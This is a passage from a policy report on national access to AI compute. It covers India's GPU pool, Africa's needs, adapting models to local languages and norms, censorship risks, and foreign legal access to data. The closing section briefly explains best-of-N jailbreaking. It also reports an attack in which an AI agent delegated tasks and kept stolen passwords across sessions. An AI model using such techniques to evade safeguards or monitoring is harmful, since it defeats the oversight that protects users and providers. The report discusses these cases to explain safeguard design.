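|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Society and Policy, November 2025 | Over 34,000 | 22,754 allocated | About two-thirds |
| Takshashila Institution, February 2026 | About 40,000 | 15,114 in use | 38% |
| Programme's letter to providers, relayed by veda.ng | 33,099 | 12,638 assigned | 38% |
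| Same letter | 33,099 | 7,418 used | 22% |

The sources probably measure different steps. The programme can approve a request before a provider has installed the chips, and a user can hold chips without running anything on them. The "in use" share in Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) matches the share assigned in the letter, so it may include chips that users held but left idle. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also puts use at a fifth, which it attributes to slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

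By the letter's figures, users were running 59% of the chips assigned to them. If they had run all of them, India would have had another 5,220 chips at work without buying any. Getting the same increase by adding chips would have taken about 23,000 more, at the pool's overall rate of use.

### Idle chips and waiting companies

In October 2026, a senior official said there was "not enough uptake" of the chips in India, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Two weeks later, the newspaper's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that companies were waiting three to four months for chips. Juspay, a payments company, had been promised delivery in three to six months and said the shortage was holding it back.

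Both accounts can be true because an idle chip in the public pool may not suit a company that needs one. A robotics firm, for example, may need a chip inside its own machine rather than a remote one. Other companies could use the pool but would have to wait for approval. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, senior researchers get automatic approval for up to 5,000 chip-hours if they pay full price. Anyone who wants the subsidy must apply to a committee, so subsidised chip-hours take longer to get. On an H100, 5,000 hours provide only about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than the MIRI draft would let a developer use without approval.

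Short leases also make compute harder to use. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that a seven-day limit made fine-tuning risky, and that more than 60% of startups asking for chips wanted them for inference. A company that answers customers' questions every day needs continuous access to chips, which a seven-day lease does not guarantee.

The Takshashila Institution would prefer to give users vouchers to spend with any cloud company that met common technical standards. Vouchers would remove much of the queue, but under a compute cap inspectors would have to monitor every company that accepted them.

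India's government has instead protected the companies that supply the chips. They can sell idle capacity abroad at commercial prices. For the next 10,000 chips, the government will also buy five years of computing time in advance and distribute it to applicants. This lets providers invest without worrying about demand, but the government will pay for any unused hours. Rhodium Group expects India's data centres to serve mainly foreign customers because domestic demand is lagging. A recipient of guaranteed compute could likewise end up renting it out for other countries' AI work. That would bring in some money but do little for the recipient's own hospitals or laboratories.

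### Africa's estimated need

The best figures for Africa come from Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan computer scientist who has tried to quantify the continent's need for chips rather than make general appeals for them. She told the panel recorded by Digital Watch that Africa needed 2.5 million chip-hours a year, rising to 7.5 million over three years, and had about 5% of that. By her figures, the current supply would equal about 14 chips running all year. She was negotiating for another 1.5 million chip-hours with a programme run by Italy and the UN Development Programme.

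These numbers are small. A thousand chips running all year provide 8.8 million chip-hours, more than the continent's estimated need three years from now. This year's need would cost $5 million at $2 an hour. Canadian and British aid agencies had already committed twice that to a compute network, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025).

The estimate probably reflects what today's researchers and companies could use. A public service that answered questions for hundreds of millions of people would need far more. Still, the estimate suggests that a modest quota of hours on a shared machine could meet most present research demand, and that if each African country received 1,000 chips, many would sit idle. Gitau also found that the countries with the most demand are not always ready to host chips. Nigeria ranks highest on demand because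 it has many internet users and strong online commerce, but it scores worse on power supply and institutions.

### What access needs

A state with guaranteed access to AI models does not need its own data centre, operators or replacement chips, but its people still need an internet connection and a device. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, estimated that 6 billion people, about three-quarters of the world, used the internet in 2025. It put the share at 94% in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones.

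A country can benefit before everyone is online, because one connected phone in a clinic can help a whole village. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI told the 2025 panel that offering AI through WhatsApp could reach people with poor connections. Someone must still build the software that links a model to patient records or crop prices. India's national hackathons and innovation challenges had led to 62 prototypes by August 2026, and public bodies had put 20 AI systems into use.

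Unused access also wastes less than unused chips. If a ministry pays by the token and sends no requests, it pays nothing, and the developer can serve someone else. An idle chip loses value as it ages. The difference shrinks if the guarantee reserves capacity for the recipient, because someone then has to pay for the machines even if no requests arrive.

### A thousand chips in three states

Suppose a small low-income state, a middle-income state and a rich state each receive 1,000 H100s. Their annual incomes per person are $700, $3,000 and $50,000, and their governments collect 15%, 15% and 40% of national income, respectively. In the middle-income state, 60% of people are online, and the other two have the average internet use for their income groups. With the 100-billion-parameter model used earlier, each state's chips can process 86 billion tokens a day.

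| | Small low-income state | Populous middle-income state | Rich mid-sized state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 5 million | 200 million | 10 million |
| People online | 1.15 million | 120 million | 9.4 million |
| Tokens available per online person per day | 75,000 | 720 | 9,100 |
| Chips needed for 1,700 tokens each | 23 | 2,400 | 190 |
| Yearly upkeep as a share of government revenue | 2.7% | 0.02% | 0.007% |

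In the small state, 23 chips could give everyone online a few short answers a day. The other 977 would be useful only if researchers or businesses used them, and the state may have very few of either. Upkeep would take 2.7% of government revenue, money that could otherwise go to needs such as health care. This state would gain more from API access, a few chips for its university, and money for electricity and internet connections. If it could sell its unused chip-hours, it might be able to pay for these itself.

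The middle-income state has enough people online to use all its chips and can easily afford the upkeep. Even a basic public service would need more than twice as many chips as the state is given. But India's experience suggests that the state would first struggle to get chip time to the right users, especially if every ministry and university had to apply to the same committee. Unreliable power could be the next obstacle, as in Nigeria. If the state solved both problems, it would soon need a larger allocation.

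The rich state can run the chips well from the first day, but it gains little from them. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, more than five times the allocation. If 100,000 of the rich state's workers used AI as heavily as Meta's employees reportedly do, they would need about 27,000 H100s. The state could rent 1,000 H100s for $17.5 million a year, so the allocation might only replace chips it would have paid for anyway. It probably needs a treaty to let it keep buying chips.

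Giving every country the same number of chips would therefore favor the states least able to use them. Dividing chips by population would help the middle-income state, but the poorest states would still receive chips they could not run.

### Learning by using chips

Supporters of compute guarantees reply that a state cannot wait for skills before it gets chips, because people acquire those skills by using chips. *Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports a view from a Duke University conference that researchers and governments without affordable compute cannot build, test or audit AI systems. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecoms regulator, told the 2025 panel that the barriers perpetuate themselves because investors put money where computing capacity already exists, which leaves other regions further behind.

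The argument that access to compute builds skills is strong for operators and researchers. Engineers learn to rescue failing training runs by doing it, and they have nowhere to practise in a country without a cluster. Sarvam released its models after receiving public chips, which offers some support. But the government had picked Sarvam from more than 500 applications, so its success is better evidence of what a skilled team can do with chips than of whether chips create skilled teams. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that by November 2026, Sarvam planned to sell a service running foreign open-weight models, including Chinese ones. They want India to judge its policy by the range of companies it creates, because the amount of compute handed out is a poor measure of that.

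Learning also takes far fewer than 1,000 chips. For about $5 million, ten universities could each have a 16-chip cluster, which the MIRI draft would allow them to run without monitoring. Using computers abroad would also train researchers, but not the staff who run a data centre. Neither kind of training would fix a country's power lines.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that governments should spend less on compute and more on data, because compute gets cheaper every year without their help and data doesn't. This is persuasive while chip makers are free to expand. If a treaty limited chip production, prices might stop falling, and a state that had put off buying chips while it built up its skills could find none left to buy. Under such a treaty, a state would want a firm claim on future chips even if it could use only a few today.

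An allocation that rises with use could provide that. Subbarao suggests something similar for Indian startups, which would receive a first allocation and earn more by showing results. A treaty might start each state with 100 chips and double the number whenever users kept at least 70% of them busy for six months. A state that met the target every time would have 800 chips after eighteen months, and the supplier would not have to install hundreds of chips before anyone was ready to use them.

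A government could run pointless jobs to reach the 70% target, so reviewers would have to check what the work produced as well as how busy the chips were. A supplier could keep a state below the target by delaying spare parts, and inspectors could do the same by taking months to approve a training run. The treaty should leave such delays out of the calculation. It would also have to help states that use little of their compute because they lack electricity or trained staff, since the rule would otherwise send most new chips to countries that were already ahead. Those states could exchange part of their unused allocation for API access, training or better power lines, and keep the right to claim the chips later.

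## Adapting a frontier model to a language and culture, or training a national one

The usual reason for using scarce chips to train a national model is that foreign models serve local people badly. Suppose a Kenyan widow asks a chatbot in Swahili whether she can keep her husband's land. A good answer requires enough Swahili to follow her question and accurate information about Kenya's inheritance law. It may also require tact about family norms, because her in-laws may think the land should go to his brothers. A model can do well on one of these and fail on another, and the fixes take very different amounts of compute.

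### How to tell what a model lacks

Researchers can test a model's language competence by asking it the same general question, such as one about chemistry, in two languages. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 languages with about 80 models in *The Masked Advantage*. They also asked questions that require local knowledge, again in both English and the local language.

On the general questions, no model did better in the local language than in English. With the average gap, a model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 51% chance in the local language. In Telugu and Nepali, its chance would be about 41%.

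The gap was smaller on the local questions, and it reversed for Chinese and French. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often recall local facts more easily in the local language, but that a weak grasp of the language hides this. The four leading closed models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most local questions better in the local language. If a state's people get poor answers, the cause may therefore be the model's weak grasp of their language, which is probably cheaper to fix than missing knowledge.

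Tests translated from English can be misleading measures of local knowledge, because a Thai version of an American exam still tests a good deal of American knowledge. *Typhoon-S* (2026), a report on a Thai model, warns that several translated tests may favour Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model that covers 119 languages. SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, reduces this problem by using questions written by native speakers where possible.

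Norms are the hardest to test because models often recognise a taboo when asked about it directly but miss it in use. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 scenarios for each of ten countries, each with a hidden local taboo. In one Turkish scenario, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful in Turkey. The model scores a point if it notices. Ten leading models recognised 83% of the taboos when asked about them directly, but noticed only 50% in the scenarios. Grok 4.20 fell from 84% to 25%.

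The scenarios can also underrate a model, because one that has learned about the bread but answers only the question asked gets no credit. Noticing a norm is different from agreeing with it, and researchers usually study agreement with questionnaires about values. *GYROval* (2026) found that changing the language or the model's assigned role, for example, could move its score by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of models stayed the same. Claims that one model is more individualist than another are therefore safer than claims that a model matches the average Kenyan.

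### Instructions and local documents

The cheapest way to adapt a model is to add instructions to every request. A ministry can tell the model to answer in Swahili, apply Kenyan law, and refer land disputes to a particular office. This works through an API and doesn't change the model's weights.

Researchers disagree about how much the language of a prompt can change a model's values. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used questions from the World Values Survey and found that the prompt's language can significantly steer a model towards a country's opinions. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that changing the language generally made no significant difference, and that the models still reflected the values of the country that built them. The two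 studies used different questions, which may explain some of the conflict. An explicit instruction about which norms to follow might have a larger effect than the prompt's language.

Retrieval adds documents to the prompt. When the widow asks her question, software searches a collection of Kenyan statutes and court rulings, copies the relevant passages into the request and instructs the model to rely on them. This suits law especially well because an official can replace a file the same day parliament amends an act, whereas a model's weights still reflect the text it was trained on.

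The search still has to find the right document, so for this kind of work a government needs a well-kept digital archive more than chips. *MSQA* (2026), a test built from natively written questions, found that general web search did not consistently close gaps in cultural knowledge, and recommends connecting models to authoritative sources in the local language. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Liip, a Zurich agency that builds a question-answering service for the city's residents, traced a wrong answer about Zurich's population partly to a search that had missed the latest figures.

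### Why some languages cost more

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers build the list from character sequences that are common in a large sample of text. If most of the sample is English, common English words get a token each, and the tokenizer cuts words in rarer scripts into fragments.

The sentence "The patient has a fever" can fit into five tokens. If the Khmer version has 20 characters, a tokenizer whose vocabulary includes common Khmer words might need six tokens for it. A tokenizer with no Khmer in its vocabulary might have to use one token for each byte. Each Khmer character takes three bytes, so the sentence would then need 60 tokens. Real tokenizers usually fall in between. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report by the national programme AI Singapore, found that the tokenizer of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models used about five times as many tokens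 for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the programme's own earlier tokenizer. At that ratio, the Khmer sentence would take 30 tokens instead of six.

Users pay for every token. Suppose a clinic's report and its summary take 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output with an efficient tokenizer. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, that costs 3.6 cents. If the same text takes five times as many tokens, it costs 18 cents, and a million reports cost $180,000 instead of $36,000. The quota of 10 billion tokens a day, shared among 50 million people, would cover the equivalent of 30 English words per person instead of about 150.

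A state with its own chips would face the same problem, and the extra tokens would also use up more of the training FLOP allowed under a cap. Either kind of guarantee could correct for this by adjusting the quota for how many tokens the same text takes in each official language.

### Retraining an existing model

Fine-tuning can add a new language to a model. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adding Welsh to an open model that supported seven other languages. The developers used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also included older material in the training so that the model would retain what it had already learned.

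Retraining seems to improve a model's command of a language more reliably than its local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues examined five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. In all five, the gap between English and the target language was smaller than in general models. Only the Greek and Polish models also seemed to have gained local knowledge.

Continued pretraining goes further by training a finished model on a large body of new text. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists several Southeast Asian models that developers made this way from Llama, Gemma or Qwen. AI Singapore built the larger model in its latest series from a Nemotron 3 model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. It trained the model on 33.5 billion tokens of regional text, translations, code and reasoning problems, and then taught it to follow instructions. The average SEA-HELM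 score rose from 49 to 63. The Tamil score rose from 22 to 56 and the Burmese score from 5 to 31, although both still trailed those of the region's larger languages.

A smaller model's score rose less, from 47 to 52, and the model got worse at some things. Its score for Tamil culture, for example, fell from 10 to 3. A state should therefore test an adapted model on each language and task before replacing the original.

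AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer and thinks this held back Tamil and Burmese. Adding Tamil words to the tokenizer's vocabulary would require new weights for each word and more training to make them useful. This can be done after a model is finished. The developers of Switzerland's national model, Apertus, doubled its vocabulary to about 266,000 entries so that it could take in images and sound (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). But it would be simpler to include the words before pretraining. A state negotiating for access could ask licensed developers to include its languages in the tokenizer and training text of their next model, which would require no chips from the state.

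### How much compute each choice takes

The table compares the estimated compute for several projects with the MIRI draft's limits of 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 FLOP for further training of finished ones. The estimates assume six operations per active parameter for each token.

| Model | Training | Estimated FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion parameters | Continued, 33.5 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 | Allowed |
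| ThaiLLM, 8 billion | Continued from Qwen3, 64 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^21 | Allowed |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | Continued, 4 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion | Continued, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^23 | Banned |
| Apertus 1.0, 8 billion | From scratch, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Apertus 1.0, 70 billion | From scratch, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned |

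The draft would easily allow adaptation on SEA-LION's scale. Oddly, Switzerland could train its small model from scratch but could not have upgraded it as it did. A higher cap would remove these problems. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes binding rules only for models above a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, far above anything in the table.

AI Singapore needed 32 Nvidia H200 chips for about eight days to pretrain its larger model further, and roughly 112 chips for one more day to finish it. That is about 8,700 chip-hours, or $17,000 at the H100 price of $2 an hour, though H200s usually cost more. Training the larger Apertus from scratch would take 1,000 H100s about six months and cost nearly $9 million, about 500 times as much. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments. Stauffacher argues that adapting open models brings most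 of the benefit for development at a fraction of the cost. These figures support the claim about cost but don't measure the benefit.

### National models against foreign ones

Early research on cultural bias examined models trained mostly on English. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that English made up roughly 92% to 95% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3. Several studies found that American models were closer to American opinion than to opinion elsewhere. That finding encouraged governments to fund their own models, on the assumption that a domestic model would reflect local culture better.

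Chae and colleagues tested the assumption on models from 2024. They collected 100 to 227 questions per language from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 88% of the Korean questions right, against 72% for the Korean company Naver's HyperClovaX. On the Thai questions it scored 73%, against 46% for a Thai model adapted from Llama 3. The exception was China, where Alibaba's Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o 85% to 82%.

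Newer models from both groups show the same pattern. Choi and colleagues ran their scenarios on 27 local models, each in its own country:

| Country | Best local model tested | Its score | Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | EXAONE-236B | 30% | 73% | 89% |
| UAE | K2-Think-V2 | 14% | 49% | 81% |
| Japan | LLM-jp-4-32B | 13% | 63% | 81% |
| India | Sarvam-105B | 7% | 41% | 63% |
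| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI, adapted from Gemma 2 | 4% | 67% | 82% |

The Korean and Indian models, trained from scratch, did better than the Indonesian adaptation. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the Indonesian model has only 9 billion parameters and dates from 2024. The comparison with Qwen is more useful to a recipient of compute. A Korean ministry could run Qwen on its own chips, and Qwen identified more than twice as many Korean taboos as the best Korean model.

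These scores probably understate how many taboos the local models can recognise. Mistral Large 3, a big French model, identified only 11% of the taboos in the French scenarios. Across all ten countries, it identified 14% unprompted but 70% when asked directly. The local models may also do much better when asked directly, but the researchers tested only the ten leading models that way.

The older complaint that foreign models miss local cultural norms still holds for some countries, though it is nearly out of date for others. The best closed model detected 90% of the taboos in the American scenarios and 89% in the Korean ones, but only 63% in the Indian scenarios and 64% in the Turkish ones.

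Apertus is a fairer test of a national model because its developers wrote a benchmark about Switzerland. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the larger version scored 60% on this benchmark and the smaller one 62%. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model similar in size to the larger version, scored 73%. The Apertus team trains only on openly available data and leaves out sites whose owners object, which may explain some of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that such limits on data make fully open models perform worse. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

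Even so, the canton of Ticino has decided to use the model to translate administrative documents, a task where Swiss languages and data protection matter more than programming or mathematics. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap, and Xu and colleagues report that its smaller version leads fully open models of its class on cultural tests.

Training on local text helps when everything else is equal. *MSQA* compared two models with 1.7 billion parameters on French questions. CroissantLLM, which specialises in French, got 13% right, and a general Qwen model got 4%. But a state usually has to choose between a modest national model and a much larger foreign one, and so far the larger one has mostly done better, even on local subjects.

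### Are values fixed in pretraining?

A model learns which opinions are normal and which are odd from the trillions of words it is pretrained on. Supporters of national training argue that fine-tuning on a few million words may teach it to give polite local answers without removing those earlier assumptions, which then reappear on questions the fine-tuning data didn't cover. They conclude that only a state that controls pretraining can have a model that reflects the state's own values.

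Some evidence indicates that what goes into a model's training affects the views it reflects. The comparison of American and Chinese models found that each group reflected its country of origin whatever the language. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2's developers filtered out training data that reflected specifically American views, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with American values.

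But American and Chinese developers also differ in how they train models after pretraining, so the comparison cannot show which stage produced the difference. Pretraining on local text doesn't guarantee local values. Chae and colleagues cite Naous and colleagues (2024), who found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic.

The Swiss case also counts against the argument. The Apertus team wrote a charter of eleven principles and applied it after pretraining. They gathered answers from Llama, Qwen and an early version of Apertus to about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects. A Chinese model, Qwen3-32B, then rated how well each answer followed the charter, and the team trained Apertus to prefer the higher-rated ones. Switzerland controlled the pretraining but still relied on later training, using a foreign model's ratings, to give Apertus its stated values.

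A proper test would give the same later training to two models pretrained on text from different countries, then compare their answers to unfamiliar questions. None of these studies did that. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a model keeps traces of its origin unless somebody works to change them. Whether the remaining traces are large enough to justify 500 times the compute is unknown. The question would matter more under an unequal cap, because recipient states could not pretrain the best models and would have to rely on later training.

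A better reason to train a national model is access to the training data, which DeepSeek and most other open-weight developers do not publish. Teo said that AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION on Apertus to get this access, because researchers need to know exactly what data a developer used. A state can therefore get this benefit without doing the pretraining itself, as long as someone else publishes the data.

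### Whose norms?

The phrase "national values" implies that a nation agrees on them. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, ask who would decide what is acceptable in a country as varied as India. India's central government owns the AI infrastructure and sets policy, but the states are often responsible for questions of culture and language. A Hindi-speaking official in Delhi and a Tamil-speaking one in Chennai could want quite different answers about language in schools.

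The Apertus team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter's principles. On average, 97% of those with an opinion agreed that chatbots should follow them. But the principles include giving clear, accurate answers and preventing harm, which few people anywhere would oppose. Respondents ranked sound knowledge and reasoning first and put support for collective decision-making, perhaps the most distinctively Swiss principle, near the bottom. Agreement with the principles doesn't show what the model should do when two of them conflict.

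People may not even agree on which subjects are controversial. When volunteers sorted prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones, they were unanimous on only 52%. The volunteers all came from the two universities that led the project, so a wider public might have disagreed more.

Cheap adaptation makes this problem easier. A government that can afford only one national model has to choose one set of answers for everyone. If adapting a model costs tens of thousands of dollars, Tamil Nadu can have its own version, and so can a religious minority or an opposition newspaper. Getting the government to let these groups use their versions is then the harder problem.

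### Adaptation as censorship

The methods that teach a model about local law can also be used for censorship and propaganda. An official could add an instruction never to discuss a strike, or limit retrieval to government documents. Fine-tuning could make the model praise the president. Filtering the pretraining text could keep the model from ever learning about an event.

Tests of cultural fit might not reveal this. One of Choi and colleagues' categories covers legal dangers such as blasphemy laws and rules on online speech. A model scores well by recognising that a planned post could break the law. Warning the user protects them, but a model with the same knowledge could refuse to write the post or report its author. A government could use its model to suppress speech and still truthfully announce that it had an excellent score for local sensitivity.

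With guaranteed API access, the developer can see the instructions and may refuse to serve the account, though this makes a foreign company the judge of a country's politics. But with guaranteed compute and open weights, a government can alter the model without asking anyone. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would be looking for forbidden training, and an adaptation the size of SEA-LION's is far too small to concern them. Stauffacher would leave rules on content entirely to each state, which would make a treaty easier to sign but offer citizens no protection.

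Openness would help more than inspection. Apertus's developers publish its charter and training data, so a journalist can check what they put in and left out. Outsiders could also ask a national model and several foreign ones the same political questions and publish the differences. They can only do this if people may still use the foreign models, so a state that wants its citizens to trust its own model has a good reason not to ban the others.

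## Who can read data sent to a foreign model

Anyone who asks a foreign model a question sends that question abroad. A government that used one for daily work would also send tax returns and medical records. The developer's machines have to process that text in readable form, and the developer's own government can sometimes demand a copy.

### The path of one medical record

Suppose a Nairobi hospital asks Claude Fable 5.2 to draft a referral letter for a patient with HIV. The hospital's software encrypts the file before sending it, so the companies whose cables carry it can see its size, timing and destination but not the diagnosis. A server at the data centre then decrypts the file, because models can't yet process encrypted text at a practical speed. The readable record stays in the server's memory for a few seconds while safety filters and the model process it. During that time, anyone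 with full control of the server, whether an administrator or a thief, could copy the record.

How long the record is kept depends on the model and the features the hospital uses. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default doesn't keep the text that API customers send or receive, except with its most capable models, for which it keeps the text for 30 days. Batch processing, which suits overnight work, stores data for 29 days, and uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. If an automated system flags a conversation as possibly harmful, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement.

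Anthropic trains on this data only with the customer's express permission. A hospital has good reason to be cautious about giving that permission, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training text, and nobody has a reliable way to remove one record from a trained model. The hospital's contract also wouldn't cover a doctor who pasted a patient's file into a personal chatbot account.

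| Stage | Who could read the record | American legal power that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | Only someone who broke the encryption | Foreign-intelligence interception |
| Processing | The developer's software; staff or intruders who control the machine | Wiretap order; foreign-intelligence directive |
| Storage for 30 days | Automated monitors; approved reviewers after a flag | Search warrant; foreign-intelligence directive |
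| Flagged storage, up to two years | Approved reviewers | The same powers |
| Training, with permission | Engineers who prepare the data; perhaps later users | The same powers, for the stored training data |
| After deletion | Nobody | None, unless an earlier order stopped the deletion |

In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. The order lasted until September. It didn't affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI didn't store their chats.

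### What American law allows

In 2013, American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails that the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Wall, Blanco and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a warrant reaches emails that an American provider controls but has chosen to store abroad. Before the Court ruled, Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act of 2018. The act added a section to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is outside the United States.

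An American court can therefore demand the Kenyan patient's file from an American company that holds it in Frankfurt. It can also demand the file from a European company that does enough business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction.

Under the CLOUD Act, investigators still normally need a warrant to get the contents of a file, and a judge must find probable cause to believe that the file contains evidence of a crime. They can more easily get records about a customer, such as names and connection times. The U.S. Code's protections for content held by a remote computing service apply when the company holds the data solely to store or process it and has no authority to read it to provide other services. A developer that keeps prompts to study misuse might not fit that description, and a court might have to decide which protections apply.

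A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. The CLOUD Act gives it a specific right to do so only if that country has signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one. For any other country, the provider must rely on the general respect that courts owe to foreign law.

Foreign-intelligence law probably matters more to a government than criminal warrants do. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies compel communications and cloud companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. The agency must expect to obtain foreign-intelligence information, which includes information about foreign affairs, but it doesn't have to suspect a crime, and a ministry can be the target. A special court reviews the procedures each year but doesn't approve individual targets.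 In 2024 Congress extended the duty to help to many more businesses with access to communications equipment. That version ran until April 2026, so negotiators would need to check the text in force when they sign. Agencies can also intercept traffic outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, without any company's help.

An intelligence agency is unlikely to care about one referral letter, but it might care a great deal about a foreign mining company's tax returns or a finance minister's medical records. Using a Chinese model would put these records within the Chinese government's reach instead, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work.

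### European limits on transfers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. A company can send such data to another country if the European Commission has found that country's protection adequate, or if the company adds safeguards such as standard contract clauses. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down a transfer arrangement with the United States, largely because Section 702 and Executive Order 12333 allowed too much surveillance and gave Europeans no effective remedy.

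The replacement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, relies on an American promise to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. It also lets Europeans take complaints to a special review court in Washington. A lower EU court upheld the arrangement in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. At first, only residents of certain European countries could use the review court. Kenyans could use it if the American government added Kenya to the list of eligible countries, which Kenya could ask for as part of an access guarantee.

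Under the GDPR, a foreign court order also doesn't justify handing over personal data unless there is a treaty between the two countries or some other legal basis. An American company with a server in Dublin could therefore receive an American order to disclose a file that European law forbids it to disclose, and risk a penalty whichever it obeyed. In June 2025, an executive of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

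If the hospital's file were on that Dublin server, Irish courts could order its disclosure and Kenyan authorities could demand the original from the hospital, so three states in all would have some legal route to the same record.

### Localisation in Kenya and India

Many governments respond by requiring organisations to keep data at home. Kenya's 2021 data-protection regulations cover systems including those for public finance and for primary and secondary health care. An organisation must either process such records on a server in Kenya or keep at least one working copy there. The Data Protection Act separately requires consent and proof of safeguards before sensitive data, such as a diagnosis, leaves the country. If the hospital met those conditions, it could keep the original in Nairobi and send a copy to a model in Virginia. Kenya would still have its records, but keeping them in Nairobi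 would not stop a foreign agency from reading the copy in Virginia.

India's rules for payments are stricter. Since 2018 its central bank has required payment companies to store domestic transaction data only in India. They may process it abroad, but must delete the foreign copy within a day. A payment company would very likely break this rule if it sent full transaction details to a foreign model whose provider keeps data for 30 days.

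For most other personal data, India's 2023 data-protection act permits transfers except to countries the government blocks. Rules issued in 2025 also let the government set conditions on making data available to foreign states. These conditions address disclosure more directly than storage rules do, but they cannot cancel an American warrant. Singh and Sengupta similarly observe that even when localisation puts data on machines inside the country, foreign companies may still access and manage it.

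### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Before June 2026, a business with sensitive data could get zero retention for any of Anthropic's generally available models if Anthropic approved. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 that month, it required 30-day retention of all traffic to the model, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It wanted to use the data to defend against new jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and to reduce false alarms.

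Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one works. A filter that checks one request at a time may miss the pattern. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

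The rule works differently on Amazon's cloud. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the text and may review it, but Anthropic doesn't receive it. If a customer has turned on routing across regions, AWS stores the text in whichever region handled the request. A ministry that chose a European region for legal reasons would need to check that setting.

Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. A bank or law firm may have strict rules on who can see confidential material, and those rules exclude Anthropic's reviewers. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise, designed with more than 100 organisations. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan it for patterns of misuse and send any warning to the customer, whose own staff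 investigate.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that this system entered public beta in November. She also describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. The attack supports Anthropic's claim that some misuse is visible only over time, but it doesn't show that Anthropic itself has to hold the data.

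The 30-day rule still holds by default. A copy of Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* from 5 December 2026 says customers must accept retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to Fable 5.2 as well. Eligible customers can temporarily use zero retention for their internal business applications while they move to the new system, but Anthropic may withdraw this arrangement.

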